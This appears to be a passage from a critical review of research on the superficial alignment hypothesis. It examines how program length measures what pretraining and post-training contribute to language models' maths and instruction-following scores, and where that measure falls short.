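David and colleagues also trained a correction on mathematics questions that had the right final answers but worked solutions taken from other questions. This lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on GSM8K from 77.6% to 23.7%. After they compressed the correction, accuracy rose to 82.9%, higher than the base model's. The mismatched solutions are unlikely to have taught the model how to solve the questions, so the compressed correction probably elicited an ability the base model already had.

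### What changes after post-training

Vergara-Browne and colleagues then compared pretrained models with their post-trained versions. Before post-training, Olmo3-7B needed a program of 5 million bits (about 0.6 megabytes) to reach its best mathematics score, 67.6%, and one of 25 million bits to reach its best IFEval score, 68.5%. SmolLM3's mathematics score levelled off only at 50 billion bits, or about 6.2 gigabytes. After post-training, lengthening the program beyond 10,000 bits hardly changed the scores. SmolLM3's best scores also rose, from 58.4% to 82.8% in mathematics and from 49.6% to 70.5% on IFEval.

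They conclude that pretraining makes strong performance possible and that post-training makes it accessible with very little extra information. Several things make the drop in program length hard to interpret.

The 6.2-gigabyte bound is probably far too high. SmolLM3's 3 billion weights take about 50 billion bits at 16 bits each, so the program behind this bound seems to store a complete retrained copy of the model. But the training data for that copy compresses to only about 30 million bits. A program that stored the data and repeated the training should get the same result and be about 1/1,600 as long, although it would take much longer to run.

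Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge that the post-training data also included training material for both GSM8K and IFEval. A model already trained on material for a test will need little further information to do well on it. To separate this effect, they repeated the comparison on translation and on e-SNLI, where a model judges how two sentences are logically related. They publish those curves but draw no separate conclusion from them, so their figures for the drop come from GSM8K and IFEval.

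Post-training may account for only part of the change. The pretrained checkpoints come from the end of the first training stage, and the developers trained both models further before post-training began. *Olmo 3* (2025), the developers' report, describes a middle stage of 100 billion tokens for Olmo3. These included about 6 billion tokens of instruction data, several sets of written-out reasoning, and a 10.7-billion-token mathematics collection that its makers had evaluated by its effect on GSM8K scores. In a trial run, about half of that collection raised the GSM8K score by 38.2 points. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) lists the GSM8K training set as part of the same collection.

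Shorter programs can't show whether later training elicited an ability or taught it, because either way the ability would end up in the weights, where a short prompt could bring it out. The pretrained Olmo3-7B already reached 67.6% with a 0.6-megabyte program, which is better evidence for elicitation.

### Replies to earlier critics

The definition includes a target score to answer Raghavendra and colleagues and Lambert, who had counted slow saturation as evidence against the hypothesis. A short program may be enough for a high score even if the maximum takes far more information. Olmo3-32B's mathematics results fit this, since even the largest programs did not score substantially higher than a 151-kilobyte one.

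The reply rebuts the argument that slow saturation refutes the hypothesis. It doesn't show that a few examples are enough to bring a model to its best performance. Vergara-Browne and colleagues leave that claim out of their version of the hypothesis.

Chen and colleagues retrained only the output layer and concluded that reasoning needs deeper changes. When Vergara-Browne and colleagues applied this method to Olmo3-7B, it produced neither short programs nor high scores. This is unsurprising, because the output matrix of a large model takes more than 200 megabytes at 16 bits per number. Failing to recover an ability this way is therefore weak evidence of how much information the ability needs.

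They make a similar point about BitDelta, which compresses the changes from fine-tuning to about 1 bit per weight. For SmolLM3, that is 3 billion bits, 100 times the size of the compressed mathematics data.

### No threshold and no style

The definition doesn't say how short a program must be, or how high its score, for an adaptation to count as superficial. Vergara-Browne and colleagues found no principled cut-off, so they report curves of length against score. This is reasonable for measurement, but it leaves the hypothesis without a clear test. They compare 151 kilobytes to the size of a single image, which makes it seem trivial, but the same space holds about 25,000 words of plain text, and several times more once compressed, which seems like a lot of teaching.

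The definition also no longer mentions style, although the original hypothesis said that alignment teaches formats. Raghavendra and colleagues used 100 news events to test new knowledge, and putting the relevant event in the prompt greatly improved the models' answers. A program that did this could store all the events in 1.25 kilobytes, at 100 bits each, so by length it would count as superficial adaptation even though it adds knowledge. Conversely, a publisher's style guide with thousands of exceptions concerns only format but would need a long program.

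Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a measure that comes closer to separating the two. As a model trains, they add up the bits needed to encode each training answer just before the model learns from it. They then subtract what the final model would need for the same number of new answers:

excess description length = total bits for n training answers − n × (average bits for a new answer)

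If 1,000 training answers take 3,000 bits to encode and the final model needs 2 bits for each new answer, the model has absorbed 1,000 bits of useful information (3,000 − 2 × 1,000). A program that stored random answers would be long, but this measure would be near zero, because memorising them doesn't help the model predict others.

In this framework, a model learns a format early and quickly, and an ability more slowly. Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend counting only the answer's tokens when measuring an ability. However, their examples are deliberately simple models of learning, and written reasoning steps don't divide neatly into format and ability.

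A small amount of information also does not always produce a small change. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) studied how well language models judge whether a human or an AI wrote a German text. Adding 2,000 correctly labelled news texts to the fine-tuning data improved a model's judgments of newspaper and textbook passages but reversed them on chat messages. In two other models with checkpoints from each stage of post-training, the weights behind the change in these judgments were in the early layers, far from the output.

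### A short program can run for years

Task complexity ignores how long a program takes to run. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) illustrate the general problem with AlphaZero, which reached superhuman strength at board games by playing against itself. The rules of a game and the learning algorithm are both simple to describe, so by program length the large trained network contains almost no information, even though AlphaZero clearly learned more than that.

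Finzi and colleagues were writing about information in general, but the objection also applies to the hypothesis. A program could store 2,000 competition problems with their answers and train a base model on them with RLVR. At 100 tokens per problem and 2 bits per token, the problems would take up 50 kilobytes. The program wouldn't need to store the responses the model writes during training, because it could generate them again. Even if the training ran for years and produced an ability that the base model had never shown, the program would not get longer. The adaptation would still count as superficial, so task complexity is not a test of whether reinforcement learning adds abilities.

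Some real training needs even less data. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on a single, carefully chosen mathematics problem improved a model's reasoning in physics, chemistry and biology.

Program length also doesn't capture differences in speed between methods that involve no training. The sampling method in *Reasoning with Sampling* gets better answers from a base model by using more computation on each one. *Power-SMC* (2026) targets the same distribution of responses and achieves comparable accuracy 7 to 40 times faster. The two programs could be about equally long, even though only the faster one may be practical.

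The definition also leaves out how much computation it takes to find a program. The 13 numbers that Morris and colleagues trained fit in 26 bytes, but finding them took three passes through GSM8K's 7,500 training problems, with four responses to each problem in each pass, or about 90,000 responses in total.

A limit on running time would answer much of this objection. Li and Liu's accessible support already includes a budget for sampling, search and training. The objection applies less to the measurements than to the definition, because Vergara-Browne and colleagues used only prompts and ordinary fine-tuning, on at most a few hundred thousand examples.

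Running time matters for one proposed use of the measure, judging whether a model's weights are safe to publish. If the weights greatly shorten the program for a harmful task, publishing them makes that task easier. But a short program that needs months on thousands of chips is no use to someone with a single computer. Measured lengths are also only upper bounds, so failing to find a short program wouldn't show that the weights were safe to publish.
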